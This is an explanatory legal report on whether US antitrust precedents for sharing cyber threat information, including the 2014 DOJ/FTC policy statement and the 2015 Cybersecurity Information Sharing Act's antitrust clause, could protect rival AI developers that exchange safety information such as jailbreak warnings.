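# Cyber threat sharing as an antitrust model for AI safety exchanges

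## What would AI developers share, and why does antitrust law matter?

Antitrust law limits what competing companies may agree on and, in some circumstances, what they may tell one another. In April 2014, the two US federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), issued the Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information (the 2014 statement). They judged that rivals rarely harm competition by sharing technical threat data. Congress then exempted such sharing from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act). AI developers, legislators and antitrust officials now cite both as a model for exchanges of safety information between rival AI companies.

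In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) finds a jailbreak, an input that makes a model bypass its safeguards. The input gets the company's own chatbot to give detailed help with breaking into a computer network, and the security team thinks it will probably work on rival chatbots too. The team drafts an email to its counterparts at three competitors and asks the company's lawyers whether it may send it. The draft gives the wording of the attack, describes how much the model could do once its safeguards had failed, outlines the filter the team is building, and mentions that next month's launch will be delayed until the filter is ready.

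### What Section 1 prohibits

The lawyers would start with Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. It covers only joint conduct. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) illustrates this with a pause in AI development. A developer that stops training a model with no express or implied understanding with anyone has probably made no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. Developers run a considerable legal risk if they sign a contract to pause together whenever one of their models fails a safety test, but none if a law orders them all to pause.

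By the same logic, a single unprompted warning about a jailbreak looks like one company acting alone, but a standing arrangement in which each developer warns the others and expects warnings in return is an agreement. Most of the exchanges under discussion for AI are standing arrangements like this.

Once a court finds an agreement, it applies one of two main tests. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that the court condemns them without examining their effects because agreements of that type are so likely to do harm. Price-fixing, dividing markets and limiting output ordinarily fall under this rule, even when the motive is good. Felstead gives the example of two developers who agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that both can keep paying for safety research. A court could treat that as plain price-fixing. For most other agreements, courts use the rule of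 reason, weighing the agreement's harm to competition against its competitive benefits.

Safety does not automatically count among those benefits. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts, objects to any test that lets agencies or courts offset a loss of competition with other kinds of gain, and thinks the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) arguably rules it out. In that case, a professional society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected that justification. This is less of an obstacle for the jailbreak email, because a model that resists attack is a better product, and better products are a competitive benefit. An agreement to launch later is much harder to defend as a competitive benefit.

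### How talking can break the law

Exchanging information can violate antitrust law even if, as in the hypothetical case, nobody wants to fix a price. In *United States v. Container Corp. of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told one another, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a customer. The Supreme Court held the exchange unlawful even though it found no agreement to keep to a price schedule. The Department of Justice (DOJ) cites the case in a paper on information exchanges. More recently, DOJ sued Agri Stats, which collected data from meat processors and circulated reports among them. The American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* summarises DOJ's allegation that the reports contained sensitive information that enabled the processors to raise prices and cut output. The case ended in a settlement.

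An information exchange can also be evidence of an unwritten cartel agreement. In July 2026 the federal Third Circuit appeals court revived a suit against Atlantic City casino-hotels that supplied current, nonpublic prices and occupancy figures to the same pricing software. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the judges found a conspiracy plausible in part because each hotel allegedly knew that its competitors were supplying such data too. The Ninth Circuit had ruled the other way in 2025 in a similar Las Vegas case, though the allegations were somewhat different, so it remains uncertain how much an exchange proves. This is why the sentence about the launch date is the dangerous one in the draft email. If three rivals read it and their own launches then slip, a plaintiff has the start of a case that they agreed to restrict output.

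Competitively sensitive information is information that helps rivals coordinate or compete less. The usual examples are prices, costs, output and future plans. Sharing it through an industry body does not remove the antitrust risk. The FTC warns trade associations that conduct that is illegal between competitors is still illegal when it happens through an association, and that information-sharing programmes and safety codes could be used to disguise price-fixing.

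Many exchanges are still lawful. FTC staff once reviewed a plan by money transmitters to share a database of agents they had dropped for breaking the law or company policy. According to the FTC, the staff thought the database was unlikely to help the companies coordinate on prices or similar matters, and likely to help them comply with anti-money-laundering law. A shared list of accounts that AI developers had closed for misuse would be fairly similar.

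### Who can sue

DOJ and the FTC can both bring civil antitrust cases, but only DOJ can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents or enforce their own state's antitrust law. Private parties can also sue, and they bring most antitrust cases. Under federal law, a person injured in their business or property by a violation recovers three times their damages, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. A company with millions of customers therefore has to worry even about violations that cost each customer very little.

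AI developers already face a suit of this type. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for industrywide cooperation on slowing AI development, and the heads of the other three companies' AI work had publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs treat those statements as an illegal pact, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their allegations are unproven and concern the pace of development, which is very different from sharing a warning about a jailbreak. Still, the subscribers were able to sue within a week of the essay, without an enforcer's agreement.

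Amodei had expected the problem, and his essay asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation.

### Whom each form of reassurance binds

US law has several instruments that can reassure a company, rather than a single waiver, and they protect it against different parties.

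| Instrument | What it is | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | A general statement of how the enforcers intend to apply the law | No court, state or private plaintiff; the agencies can withdraw it |
| Business review letter | DOJ's written answer on whether it intends to challenge a specific proposed arrangement | No court, state or private plaintiff; DOJ can change its view |
| FTC advisory opinion | Advice from the FTC or its staff on a specific proposal | No court, state or private plaintiff; the FTC can rescind it |
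| Statutory exemption | A provision of law that takes defined conduct out of antitrust liability | Federal enforcers, courts and private plaintiffs; its effect on state law depends on its wording |
| Affirmative defence | A defence that the accused company must itself plead and prove | Courts, once the company has proved it |

Guidance is the quickest option to issue but also the easiest to withdraw. In their 2000 *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, the FTC and Department of Justice acknowledged that companies might avoid useful collaboration if they believed antitrust law was hostile to agreements between rivals. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. In February 2026, under new leadership, they opened a public inquiry into a replacement, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson complained that the withdrawal had left businesses without clear guidance.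 An article on Mondaq, a site that carries commentary by law firms, notes that guidance governs only the agencies' own discretion, but courts may treat it as persuasive in private and state cases while it is in effect.

A business review letter is more specific. The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* explains that the department has no authority to give advisory opinions to private parties and can only state its enforcement intentions. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a company may rely only on a signed letter, and no official may give oral clearance. So when Stanley Woodward, the head of DOJ's Antitrust Division, offered in September 2026 to meet any AI developer with a concern, as Mondaq reports, the meeting would have given the developer no assurance it could rely on. Even a letter states the division's intentions only as of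 its date. Patently-O (2013), a patent-law blog, hosts a text, apparently DOJ's own, in which the division reserves the right to sue later if the public interest requires it. According to the same text, the division had never brought a criminal case after a favourable letter when the company had disclosed everything.

DOJ issued more than 150 of these letters between 1991 and 2021, then let the programme lapse and revived it in July 2026. Answers generally took three to six months, and Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026) suggests that staff shortages could make them slower. That is too slow for a single jailbreak, which attackers may be exploiting the same afternoon, but it could work for a standing exchange set up in advance. DOJ's *What Is A Business Review?* lists what applicants should provide: who will and will not take part, the purpose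 of the exchange, a sample of everything they will exchange, and the safeguards against disclosing firm-specific information to competitors. AI developers might struggle with the last item, since a report on a model's failure is almost inherently firm-specific.

The FTC has a counterpart, the staff advisory opinion, which trade associations can request when they are unsure whether a proposed rule is lawful. The commission can still sue after its staff has given advice.

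Only Congress can create a new exemption, though an agency can interpret an existing one. Mondaq's article warns against using "exemption", "safe harbor" and "guidance" as if they meant the same thing. Congress can also grant partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees qualifying joint research a rule-of-reason inquiry and limits damages to the actual loss but, as Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, it excludes agreements that restrict output. An affirmative defence is also partial protection. It can defeat a private suit outright, but the company must prove it and may have to produce documents and witnesses for years before it benefits.

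Felstead argues for legal protection because the prospect of a lawsuit can deter companies from collaborating on safety, even though most such collaborations might well survive one. He cites Anthropic, which told a federal agency in 2024 that regulators should issue guidance on permissible safety coordination. But companies have their own reasons to ask for legal protection, so such a request is fairly weak evidence that the law is preventing any collaboration.

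### The information itself

In computer security, companies often share through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). This is a body, usually a non-profit, to which the companies of one industry report the threats they meet; its staff analyse the reports and send warnings to the other members. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies each have one. The nearest thing in AI is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body through which several frontier developers share safety and security information. What they and others might want to share falls into roughly seven kinds:

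- Attacker and account indicators: internet addresses, payment traces and account details of people who misuse a model.
- Jailbreaks: the inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, and the methods for finding them.
- Safeguards: the filters, monitoring and refusal training that block misuse, and how often they fail.
- Dangerous-capability results: findings from tests of whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks.
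- Incident reports: accounts of accidents, break-ins and near misses.
- Training methods: techniques that make a model safer or easier to control, and sometimes more capable as well.
- Release plans: when a developer will launch a model, with which abilities and on what conditions.

Mondaq's article likens threat indicators, model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques to the information shared in cybersecurity. Model capabilities, release timing and investment in training are closer to competitively sensitive information. The draft email contains both kinds, and the security team would have trouble separating them, because rivals can judge how urgent a jailbreak is only if they know what it made the model do.

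A malware signature, the standard example of cyber threat data, is a pattern that security software uses to recognise a malicious program. It describes the attacker's tool and reveals almost nothing about the company that found it. A jailbreak, by contrast, describes a weakness in the company's own product, and a dangerous-capability result describes what that product can do, which is what AI developers compete on. It is therefore unclear whether a rule made for malware signatures also suits jailbreaks and capability results.

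## Why did US agencies say in 2014 that sharing cyber threat information rarely harms competition?

The rule for malware signatures comes from the *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, a nine-page document that DOJ and the FTC published on 10 April 2014. The statement explained how the agencies already judged exchanges of threat data between competitors and did not change the law. The agencies concluded that such exchanges were "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition". At the launch, Bill Baer, the head of DOJ's Antitrust Division, called the matter an "antitrust no-brainer" and told companies they were fine as long as they kept subjects such as pricing and output out of the conversation (*Assistant Attorney General Bill Baer Speaks at the Pen and Pad Briefing*).

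### What prompted the statement

Some companies were already sharing threat data in 2014, either informally or through their industries' ISACs. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said others held back because their legal advisers had told them that sharing information with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies' statement is good evidence that this worry existed, but it gives little indication of how much sharing the worry prevented, because it does not say how many companies had received this advice or what information they withheld as a result.

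Businesses had been pressing the government to help them share information about threats instead of prescribing security rules, and they named antitrust law among the legal risks in their way, according to *FTC and DOJ Release Guidance on Antitrust Implications of Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2014), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The legal blog Inside Privacy also reported that worries about sharing between private companies had spread through the business community.

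The White House also wanted more sharing. The law firm Hunton traces the policy to 2011, when the Obama administration proposed a cybersecurity law with provisions to encourage sharing. An executive order in February 2013 then stressed the government's role in passing information to companies. By the spring of 2014, according to an article in the National Law Review, attackers had recently broken into retailers' databases and public concern was high. Congress had still not passed a law on sharing, but the antitrust agencies could explain their enforcement policy without one.

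### How the agencies reasoned

The agencies began with the rule of reason, which they typically apply to information exchanges in every industry. They compare competition with and without the agreement. The agreement is a problem if it increases companies' ability or incentive to raise prices profitably or to reduce output, quality, service or innovation. When harm looks likely, the agencies examine the agreement in more depth and weigh any efficiency gains against the harm. Sometimes they can tell from the nature of the agreement alone that it does no harm.

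Under this test, the agencies treat information about prices, output, costs or strategy as more sensitive than other information, and information about current operations and future plans as more sensitive than historical information. They also consider how detailed the information is and the setting in which companies share it. The agencies cited *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), in which the Supreme Court observed that exchanging even price data does not always harm competition and can sometimes increase it.

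The agencies then applied the test to cyber threat information, starting with companies' reasons for sharing it. They said companies "virtually always" do so to protect their networks and deter attacks. They offered no evidence for this, but it is plausible, since a malware signature has few other uses. However, they would give weight to this purpose only if the sharing was not part of a conspiracy of the type that typically harms competition.

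The agencies next considered the nature of the information, which takes up the largest part of their argument. Cyber threat information is usually very technical, and they gave two examples. One is the threat signature, which they likened to a fingerprint. A company that receives a new signature can search its own systems for the same string of data and stop the attack. The other is a denial-of-service attack, in which the attacker floods a system with useless traffic until real users cannot get through. A company that knows the internet address the traffic comes from, or the network entry point it targets, can block it. The recipient learns nothing in either case about what the sender charges, produces or plans.

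The agencies listed four kinds of information that companies might share in this way:

- Incident or threat reports.
- Indicators, such as malicious web addresses, the email addresses of senders, computer code, file hashes (short codes that identify a file by its contents) and technical traits of malware, for example that it arrives as a PDF of a certain size.
- Threat signatures, which typically combine several indicators and which automated systems often use to detect or block a threat.
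- Alerts, which give timely notice of a threat or of suspicious activity.

The 2014 statement's footnotes explain indicators, signatures and alerts, but not incident reports. This gap matters because an incident report can contain much more than a signature. If a manufacturer told its rivals that an attack had shut its largest plant for a month, it would be telling them about its output as well as the attack.

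Finally, the agencies thought the exchange was "unlikely in the abstract" to harm competition, because the category of information was limited and companies could hardly use it to raise prices or to cut output, quality, service or innovation. They noted that many companies already had compliance programmes to stop employees from sharing competitively sensitive information. But they also called such analysis "intensely fact-driven", and they had few facts to go on. DOJ had reviewed only one cybersecurity exchange, before it began, and the agencies cited no study of how the existing ISACs had affected prices or competition. Their conclusion was a fairly convincing but untested inference from the type of information.

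The agencies warn in the last footnote that "antitrust issues could arise" if companies use an exchange as a cover to fix prices, divide markets or otherwise limit competition. DOJ had been more specific in August 1998, when it approved a plan by the National Association of Manufacturers to share remedies for the Year 2000 problem (the risk that older computers would misread the date at the turn of the century). It said it would be concerned if companies used the programme to exchange prices, or to agree not to compete for particular business or not to deal with certain suppliers. An agreement about suppliers is probably the most realistic danger in security work, because companies that share information about an insecure product may well be tempted to drop its maker together.

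### The reasoning as five premises

The agencies did not set out their reasons as a list. The numbering below is this report's own, and later sections refer to it.

1. The information is technical and narrow.
2. It reveals no prices, output or business plans.
3. It concerns an outside attacker.
4. Sharing it makes companies more secure and efficient.
5. Safeguards can keep other information out.

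The agencies' conclusion depends mostly on the second premise. Technical information can be competitively sensitive. A chip maker's production yields, for example, are highly technical and would be valuable to its rivals. But the agencies were reassured that a competitor learns nothing useful about a company from the threat signatures or hostile internet addresses it passes on. They could also weigh the security benefit in the fourth premise against any harm to competition. By a "properly designed" exchange, they meant one with the safeguards in the fifth premise.

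The agencies never stated the third premise outright, but nearly all their examples describe an attacker's tools, addresses or methods. The premise is slightly narrower than their definition of a threat, which they took from the administration's 2011 proposal. That definition covers any action that may lead to unauthorised access to an information system, or to its manipulation or impairment, so it would include an employee who copied files without permission. Still, the premise explains much of why sharing this information rarely harms competition, because a company that describes an attacker's methods reveals little about its own business.

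### The letter to the electric power industry

The agencies traced their position to a business review letter that DOJ sent on 2 October 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit research organisation for the power industry. Energy companies depended on computers that linked them to suppliers, customers and rivals, and they feared that attackers would exploit the links. A presidential commission had concluded in 1997 that cooperation within industry was the quickest and most efficient way to protect critical infrastructure. The institute wanted to organise such cooperation and asked whether DOJ would object.

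The proposal covered much more than signatures. According to the Department of Justice, participants would exchange two main types of information. The first was good security practice: how to look for weaknesses, detect and repel a break-in, restore essential functions after a successful attack, and make directors and staff aware of the risks. The second was a product-by-product account of the weaknesses that participants had found in their equipment and computer systems, including the results of security tests, proposed fixes, and any doubts about whether the fixes worked. Participants might later share live data about attacks.

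DOJ based its approval on limits the institute had offered. Everything exchanged had to relate directly to physical or cyber security. Participants would not discuss specific prices for equipment or systems, or exchange any company's own prices, capacity or future plans. Suppliers could not use the programme to discuss or negotiate among themselves how they would deal with any participant. Neither the institute nor any participant would recommend for or against a particular supplier's products. Each company would decide for itself what to buy and how much risk to accept. Membership was open on equal terms to every company directly involved in producing, transmitting or distributing energy, with separate categories for indirect participants and for suppliers.

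DOJ concluded that the bans on discussing price, purchasing and "future product innovation" should be enough to avoid any threat to competition, as long as participants shared only security information. It added that the programme could help competition if it lowered security costs and consumers benefited from the savings.

One part of the plan seems to conflict with the ban on discussing innovation. The institute expected that the exchange might produce common security specifications for future equipment, which it would give to all the affected manufacturers and suppliers. DOJ did not explain how participants could agree on such specifications without discussing future products. It may have seen a difference between buyers who say what level of security they need and competitors who reveal what they are about to launch, but it did not draw that distinction in the letter.

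The exchange of product weaknesses also fits poorly with the premise that the information concerns an outside attacker, because a flaw in a control system exists whether or not anyone has attacked it. But the power companies bought most of this equipment. They sold electricity, and a flaw in a purchased control system revealed little about how they competed in selling it. DOJ's letter is therefore a good precedent for companies that share weaknesses in products they buy, but a weaker one for companies that share weaknesses in products they sell.

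By 2014, DOJ had been relying on the technical character of exchanged information for two decades. In a favourable letter about a different venture in January 1993, it noted that the participants would exchange information "solely of a technical nature".

### The first application

DOJ first applied the 2014 statement to TruSTAR, a platform planned by the security company CyberPoint International. Member companies could use it to report attacks to one another anonymously. A report would describe an attempted attack, its target, whatever was known about the attackers, and possible remedies. Other members could ask follow-up questions, and all could discuss their responses in an anonymous forum. DOJ announced in October 2014 that it would not challenge the plan.

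The Department of Justice's *Digest of Business Reviews* gives three reasons why DOJ thought the agreement was unlikely to harm competition. First, the agreement's purpose and nature did not suggest harm to competition or consumers. Second, the information was highly technical and unlikely to help companies coordinate. DOJ supported this point by citing the statement it had issued with the FTC six months earlier. Third, the platform had adequate safeguards against exchanging competitively sensitive information.

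Safeguards were more prominent in the CyberPoint review than in the April 2014 statement. In the statement they appear in the account of the general test and in a footnote about compliance programmes, whereas in the review they were one of three main reasons. The Department of Justice's press release described the most important ones: members could submit reports with complete anonymity, and everyone had to agree not to share competitively sensitive information before taking part in any sharing. Fagan and Dantiki, two lawyers who analysed the letter for Inside Privacy, add that membership was open to any company that accepted this ban, was in good standing and had an identification number from Dun and Bradstreet, a business-data firm. The platform would also treat all members from the same industry equally and encrypt their communications. Fagan and Dantiki point out that none of these features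 was decisive alone, so a company planning a new exchange cannot tell which of them it could safely leave out.

In both cybersecurity reviews, DOJ relied on the type of information and the rules for handling it, not on the members being weak or distant competitors. This suggests that close competitors can use the reviews as precedents too. By contrast, when DOJ cleared a plan in 2012 by seven operators of nuclear power plants to share staff, equipment and good practice, it did so partly because the plan might improve safety, but also because the seven competed only in limited geographical areas, where they did not set the market price of electricity.

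DOJ does not always give a favourable answer, however. In March 2013, it declined to say whether it would challenge a proposed financial exchange for patent licences, because the idea was new and it could not tell whether the exchange would harm competition. It did so even though it saw possible benefits and thought the safeguards against sharing sensitive information were adequate. CyberPoint's platform, by contrast, was a new version of something DOJ had already approved. A company that proposes an unfamiliar type of exchange may well get no answer.

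As in any advance review, DOJ relied in both cybersecurity letters on the organiser's description of the exchange. It also reserved the right to sue later, as it usually does. The letters are therefore evidence only of which designs DOJ found acceptable as described.

### What the statement leaves unprotected

Law firms disagreed about the value of the 2014 statement. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock* (2014) welcomed it as the clarity that critical industries needed. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) was more doubtful. It noted that the agencies had offered no safe harbour or protection from liability, and that many companies had supported legislation mainly to get such protection. Braverman (2014), in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity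 Information*, added that companies remained exposed under privacy law, which matters when an incident report contains customers' data.

Venable and Braverman had the stronger argument, since agency guidance does not bind private plaintiffs. Baer told reporters that companies with proper safeguards could share threat information "without antitrust risk". But the text he was presenting, which a company's lawyers would have to work from, describes only what is likely and leaves each exchange to be judged on its facts.

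The CyberPoint letter did not change this, but it gave the lawyers a worked example. Venable's *DOJ Letter on Cybersecurity Offers Guidance for Association-Sponsored Information Exchanges* (2014) treated it as a reminder that trade associations should still review every proposed exchange for antitrust risk.

### Whether the statement still stands

The 2014 statement relies on guidance that the agencies have since withdrawn. Its general test comes largely from their 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which it quotes at length, and its footnotes cite 1996 policy statements on health care. The agencies withdrew the health care statements in 2023, according to the law firm McCarter & English. Another firm, ArentFox Schiff, says many companies and associations had relied on the safe harbours for information sharing that ended that year. The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines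 on 11 December 2024, after the FTC's commissioners voted three to two.

For the second withdrawal, the agencies said the guidelines failed to account for newer technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing, and risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in antitrust statutes", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). Stevens & Lee's *DOJ and FTC Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* reports that the agencies also cited court decisions that the guidelines did not reflect. The FTC told businesses to consult the statutes and case law instead.

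The withdrawal of the guidelines does not overturn the reasoning about cyber threats. The rule of reason comes from the courts, so the agencies could not have withdrawn it. In a passage quoted by BakerHostetler, they conceded that some parts of the guidelines might still describe the law accurately. Morgan Lewis' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reports that the agencies also cautioned against reading the withdrawal as a change in how they would scrutinise collaborations. DOJ did not mention the guidelines when it wrote to the Electric Power Research Institute six months after they came out. It based its conclusion on the type of information and the limits on the exchange, which are also the main grounds for the 2014 statement.

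The complaint about safe harbours does not fit the 2014 statement very well either, because the agencies never promised that any exchange was lawful. A company with a borderline case can still quote the relevant passage from the statement, but the official guidelines behind it, which explained how to assess information less obviously harmless than a malware signature, have been withdrawn.

DOJ has meanwhile taken a stricter line on information exchanges in general. In February 2026 it filed a statement of interest in a class action against four producers of frozen potato products, whose customers accuse them of sharing sales and volume data through an analytics platform. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Clarifies Stance On Information-sharing Practices With Statement Of Interest* (2026), DOJ argued that no exchange is presumed lawful, even when the data is aggregated, anonymous and about the past.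 It also argued that companies act jointly if each supplies information expecting the others to do the same, even if the data goes through an intermediary.

That position weakens one reassurance in the CyberPoint letter, the anonymity of the platform's members. A platform that hides its members' names is still a joint arrangement under Section 1, and anonymity does not make it lawful. But the potato producers allegedly shared sales figures, and DOJ's argument depends on how knowing such figures can soften price competition, which sharing a hostile internet address cannot do. The filing makes it more important that an exchange share only threat data, but barely changes the case for sharing it.

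The best evidence that the agencies still stand by the 2014 statement is what DOJ's Stanley Woodward said at the New York event in September 2026, where he offered to meet AI developers. He said that the existing cybersecurity guidance sets out how far companies may coordinate against the risk of attack. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he also said that the administration was considering whether to update the guidance for threats from AI, which he would be unlikely to say if the agencies had already dropped it.

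Woodward's remarks support treating the statement as current policy, and they are stronger evidence than DOJ's website. The department labels Baer's speech and the CyberPoint press release as archived content that may be outdated, but that label applies to old press material and does not withdraw any policy. The page for the letter itself, *Response To CyberPoint International (BR) Request For Business Review Letter*, lists an update date of 14 September 2026, which may reflect only routine maintenance.

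When the agencies concluded in 2014 that companies could share threat data, they were applying ordinary antitrust law. Congress did not exempt such sharing until it passed the 2015 Act, 20 months after the agencies' statement. That order matters when the two are cited together as a model for AI, but some recent commentary reverses it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, published in October 2026, describes the statement as having appeared "against the backdrop" of the Act. The article also lists "defensive measures" among the information that the statement covers, but that term comes from the Act, and the agencies did not use it in 2014.

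## What does the antitrust clause of the 2015 Act exempt, and does it reach AI?

The 2014 statement described how two agencies meant to use their discretion. In the 2015 Act, Congress wrote a rule that also binds courts and private plaintiffs. Its antitrust clause, section 104(e), protects companies that tell one another about threats to computer systems and the data on them. This covers some of what AI developers want to share, such as how a thief copied a model from a company's servers. It does not cover a finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody is attacking a computer. Lawyers could argue either way about many jailbreaks.

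### Why Congress legislated after the 2014 statement

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), a report on an early version of the bill, explains why lawmakers wanted a statute. The committee put losses from cyberattacks in the billions of dollars and cited destructive attacks on Sony Pictures and the Las Vegas Sands casino company. After hundreds of conversations with officials and companies, it concluded that fear of lawsuits was discouraging companies from monitoring their own networks and sharing what they found. It wanted to remove legal barriers and "the threat of unnecessary litigation".

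The committee dealt with privacy at much greater length than antitrust, because a company that monitors its network may read its users' traffic, and a company that passes on what it finds may give away personal data. On antitrust, the committee acknowledged that sharing threat information "might otherwise be a potential violation of anti-trust laws". It named no case in which anyone had sued over such sharing.

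A year earlier, DOJ and the FTC had said that this sharing rarely harms competition. That is compatible with the committee's concern, because the agencies were describing their own enforcement and the committee was worried about anyone who might sue. But the committee did not mention the 2014 statement when it explained the need for the bill or the purpose of the antitrust clause, so it is only a reasonable inference that lawmakers found the statement insufficient. The committee's report adds little to the evidence that antitrust law itself was keeping companies from sharing information.

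Another limitation of the committee's report is that it describes the bill the committee approved in the spring of 2015, not the different text Congress enacted that December. The committee's antitrust clause covered cyber threat indicators (technical information that describes or identifies a threat) and assistance, but not defensive measures, such as a filter that blocks an attack. An undated bill text in the Cyber Policy Portal, an online database, also omits defensive measures. Congress added them before the bill became law, so the enacted clause is broader than the report suggests.

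### What the clause exempts

The clause, as it now stands in the U.S. Code, provides that certain exchanges between private entities "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws". This is stronger than a defence that reduces damages, because neither DOJ nor a customer has grounds for an antitrust case if the conduct is not a violation.

The term "private entity" covers almost any non-government body. The definition in the U.S. Code includes individuals, companies and non-profits, along with their employees and agents, so both an industry body such as the FMF and its members qualify. Local governments that supply water, gas or electricity also count, but foreign powers do not. The definition does not require a company to be American, so a privately owned foreign developer appears to qualify, but a government-controlled one may not.

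The clause protects entities that "exchange or provide" information, so it covers both a single unprompted warning and ongoing sharing arrangements, which need the protection more.

Companies may exchange or provide cyber threat indicators, defensive measures, and assistance with preventing, investigating or mitigating a cybersecurity threat. Congress defined the first two in detail but left "assistance" undefined, which makes it the most flexible of the three and the hardest to predict. The clause mentions information and assistance separately, which suggests that assistance can be something other than information. For example, a developer could probably lend a rival two engineers to trace a break-in.

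The exchange must also have a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting an information system, or the data on it, from a threat or vulnerability. A second paragraph of the clause requires the information or assistance to help prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. A company that shared a report of a flaw mainly to turn its rivals against a supplier would therefore risk losing the exemption, even if the report was accurate.

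A company can probably rely on the clause when it shares a flaw that no attacker has yet used. The second paragraph mentions threats but not vulnerabilities, which could support the opposite reading, but that reading is weak because telling others about a flaw before anyone exploits it is an ordinary way of preventing a threat.

The words "under this subchapter" create a further uncertainty, because they require the exchange to take place under the Act. The Act also requires companies to protect what they share from unauthorised access. Before sharing an indicator, they must remove personal information they know to be unrelated to the threat, or use software that does so. It is unclear from the clause whether a company that skips these steps loses its antitrust exemption along with its other protection. A cautious exchange would build both steps into its procedures, especially if it handled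 AI prompts, since users often write about themselves in them.

The clause covers companies sharing information and helping one another, but not what they then agree to do. Three developers may tell one another about a flaw in a data-centre chip, but the clause does not protect an agreement among them not to buy it.

#### State antitrust law

The exemption applies to the main federal antitrust statutes and to the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition. It also applies to state antitrust law, but only so far as that law is consistent with federal law. Read literally, the exemption would not protect companies from the type of state law from which they would most need protection. For example, a state ban on all exchanges of technical information between competitors would fall outside the exemption because it would be inconsistent with federal law.

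Other provisions probably close most of this gap. Section 104(c) authorises companies to share indicators and defensive measures "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Section 108(k) overrides any state law that "restricts or otherwise expressly regulates" an activity the Act authorises. A state could argue that a general antitrust law does not expressly regulate threat sharing. Its case would be stronger for assistance, which section 104(c) does not mention. A national exchange that shares only indicators and defensive measures therefore faces little risk under state law, and one that also lends staff faces slightly more.

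### What companies still may not exchange

The exemption begins with an exception for the conduct in section 108(e). Under that section, nothing in the Act permits companies to fix prices, divide a market between competitors, monopolise a market or try to, or take part in a boycott. It also does not permit them to exchange any of the following:

- Price or cost information.
- Customer lists.
- "Information regarding future competitive planning".

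The committee said the exemption should be read together with these limits, and that it did not intend to protect anticompetitive behaviour "under the guise of cybersecurity".

Section 108(e) leaves all of this conduct subject to ordinary antitrust law and does not itself make any of it illegal. An agreement on prices would be illegal per se, but a court would normally judge an exchange of cost information under the rule of reason and might well find it lawful.

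The exception also overrides the exemption when a fact is both threat information and commercially sensitive. A company that reports an attack may want to say that repairs will cost $40 million and delay a product until spring. The repair cost is part of the harm the attack caused, which a cyber threat indicator can describe. But it is also cost information, and the new release date is competitive planning, so the company should assume that the exemption covers neither.

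The third item on the list, future competitive planning, matters most for AI developers. It covers the launch date in the draft email about a jailbreak under almost any reading. An unreleased model's abilities are harder to classify, because they are facts about a product that already exists inside the company, but a rival that learns them also learns roughly what the company will sell next. The list does not mention technical know-how, so it does not bar a company from giving its rivals a valuable security technique if the technique qualifies as a defensive measure and the company shares it for a cybersecurity purpose.

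### The separate protection from lawsuits

Commentary on the Act often refers generally to its "liability protection," which can mean either the antitrust clause or section 106. Section 106 is a separate protection for companies that overlaps with the antitrust clause but also covers other kinds of lawsuits.

| | Antitrust clause, section 104(e) | Liability protection, section 106(b) |
|---|---|---|
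| Conduct | Exchanging or providing indicators, defensive measures or assistance | Sharing or receiving indicators or defensive measures |
| Claims | Antitrust claims | Claims of any kind |
| Procedure | No special procedure | The court must dismiss the case promptly |
| Main condition | A cybersecurity purpose, and none of the conduct in section 108(e) | Sharing that complies with the Act |

Section 106 also protects companies that monitor information systems in line with the Act. For a company facing an antitrust suit over a shared indicator, the most useful part is probably the requirement that courts dismiss the suit promptly, which could spare it years of litigation. But a plaintiff could still dispute whether the information was an indicator, and the court would have to settle that first. Companies can rely less on an early dismissal as the information they exchange becomes broader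 and vaguer.

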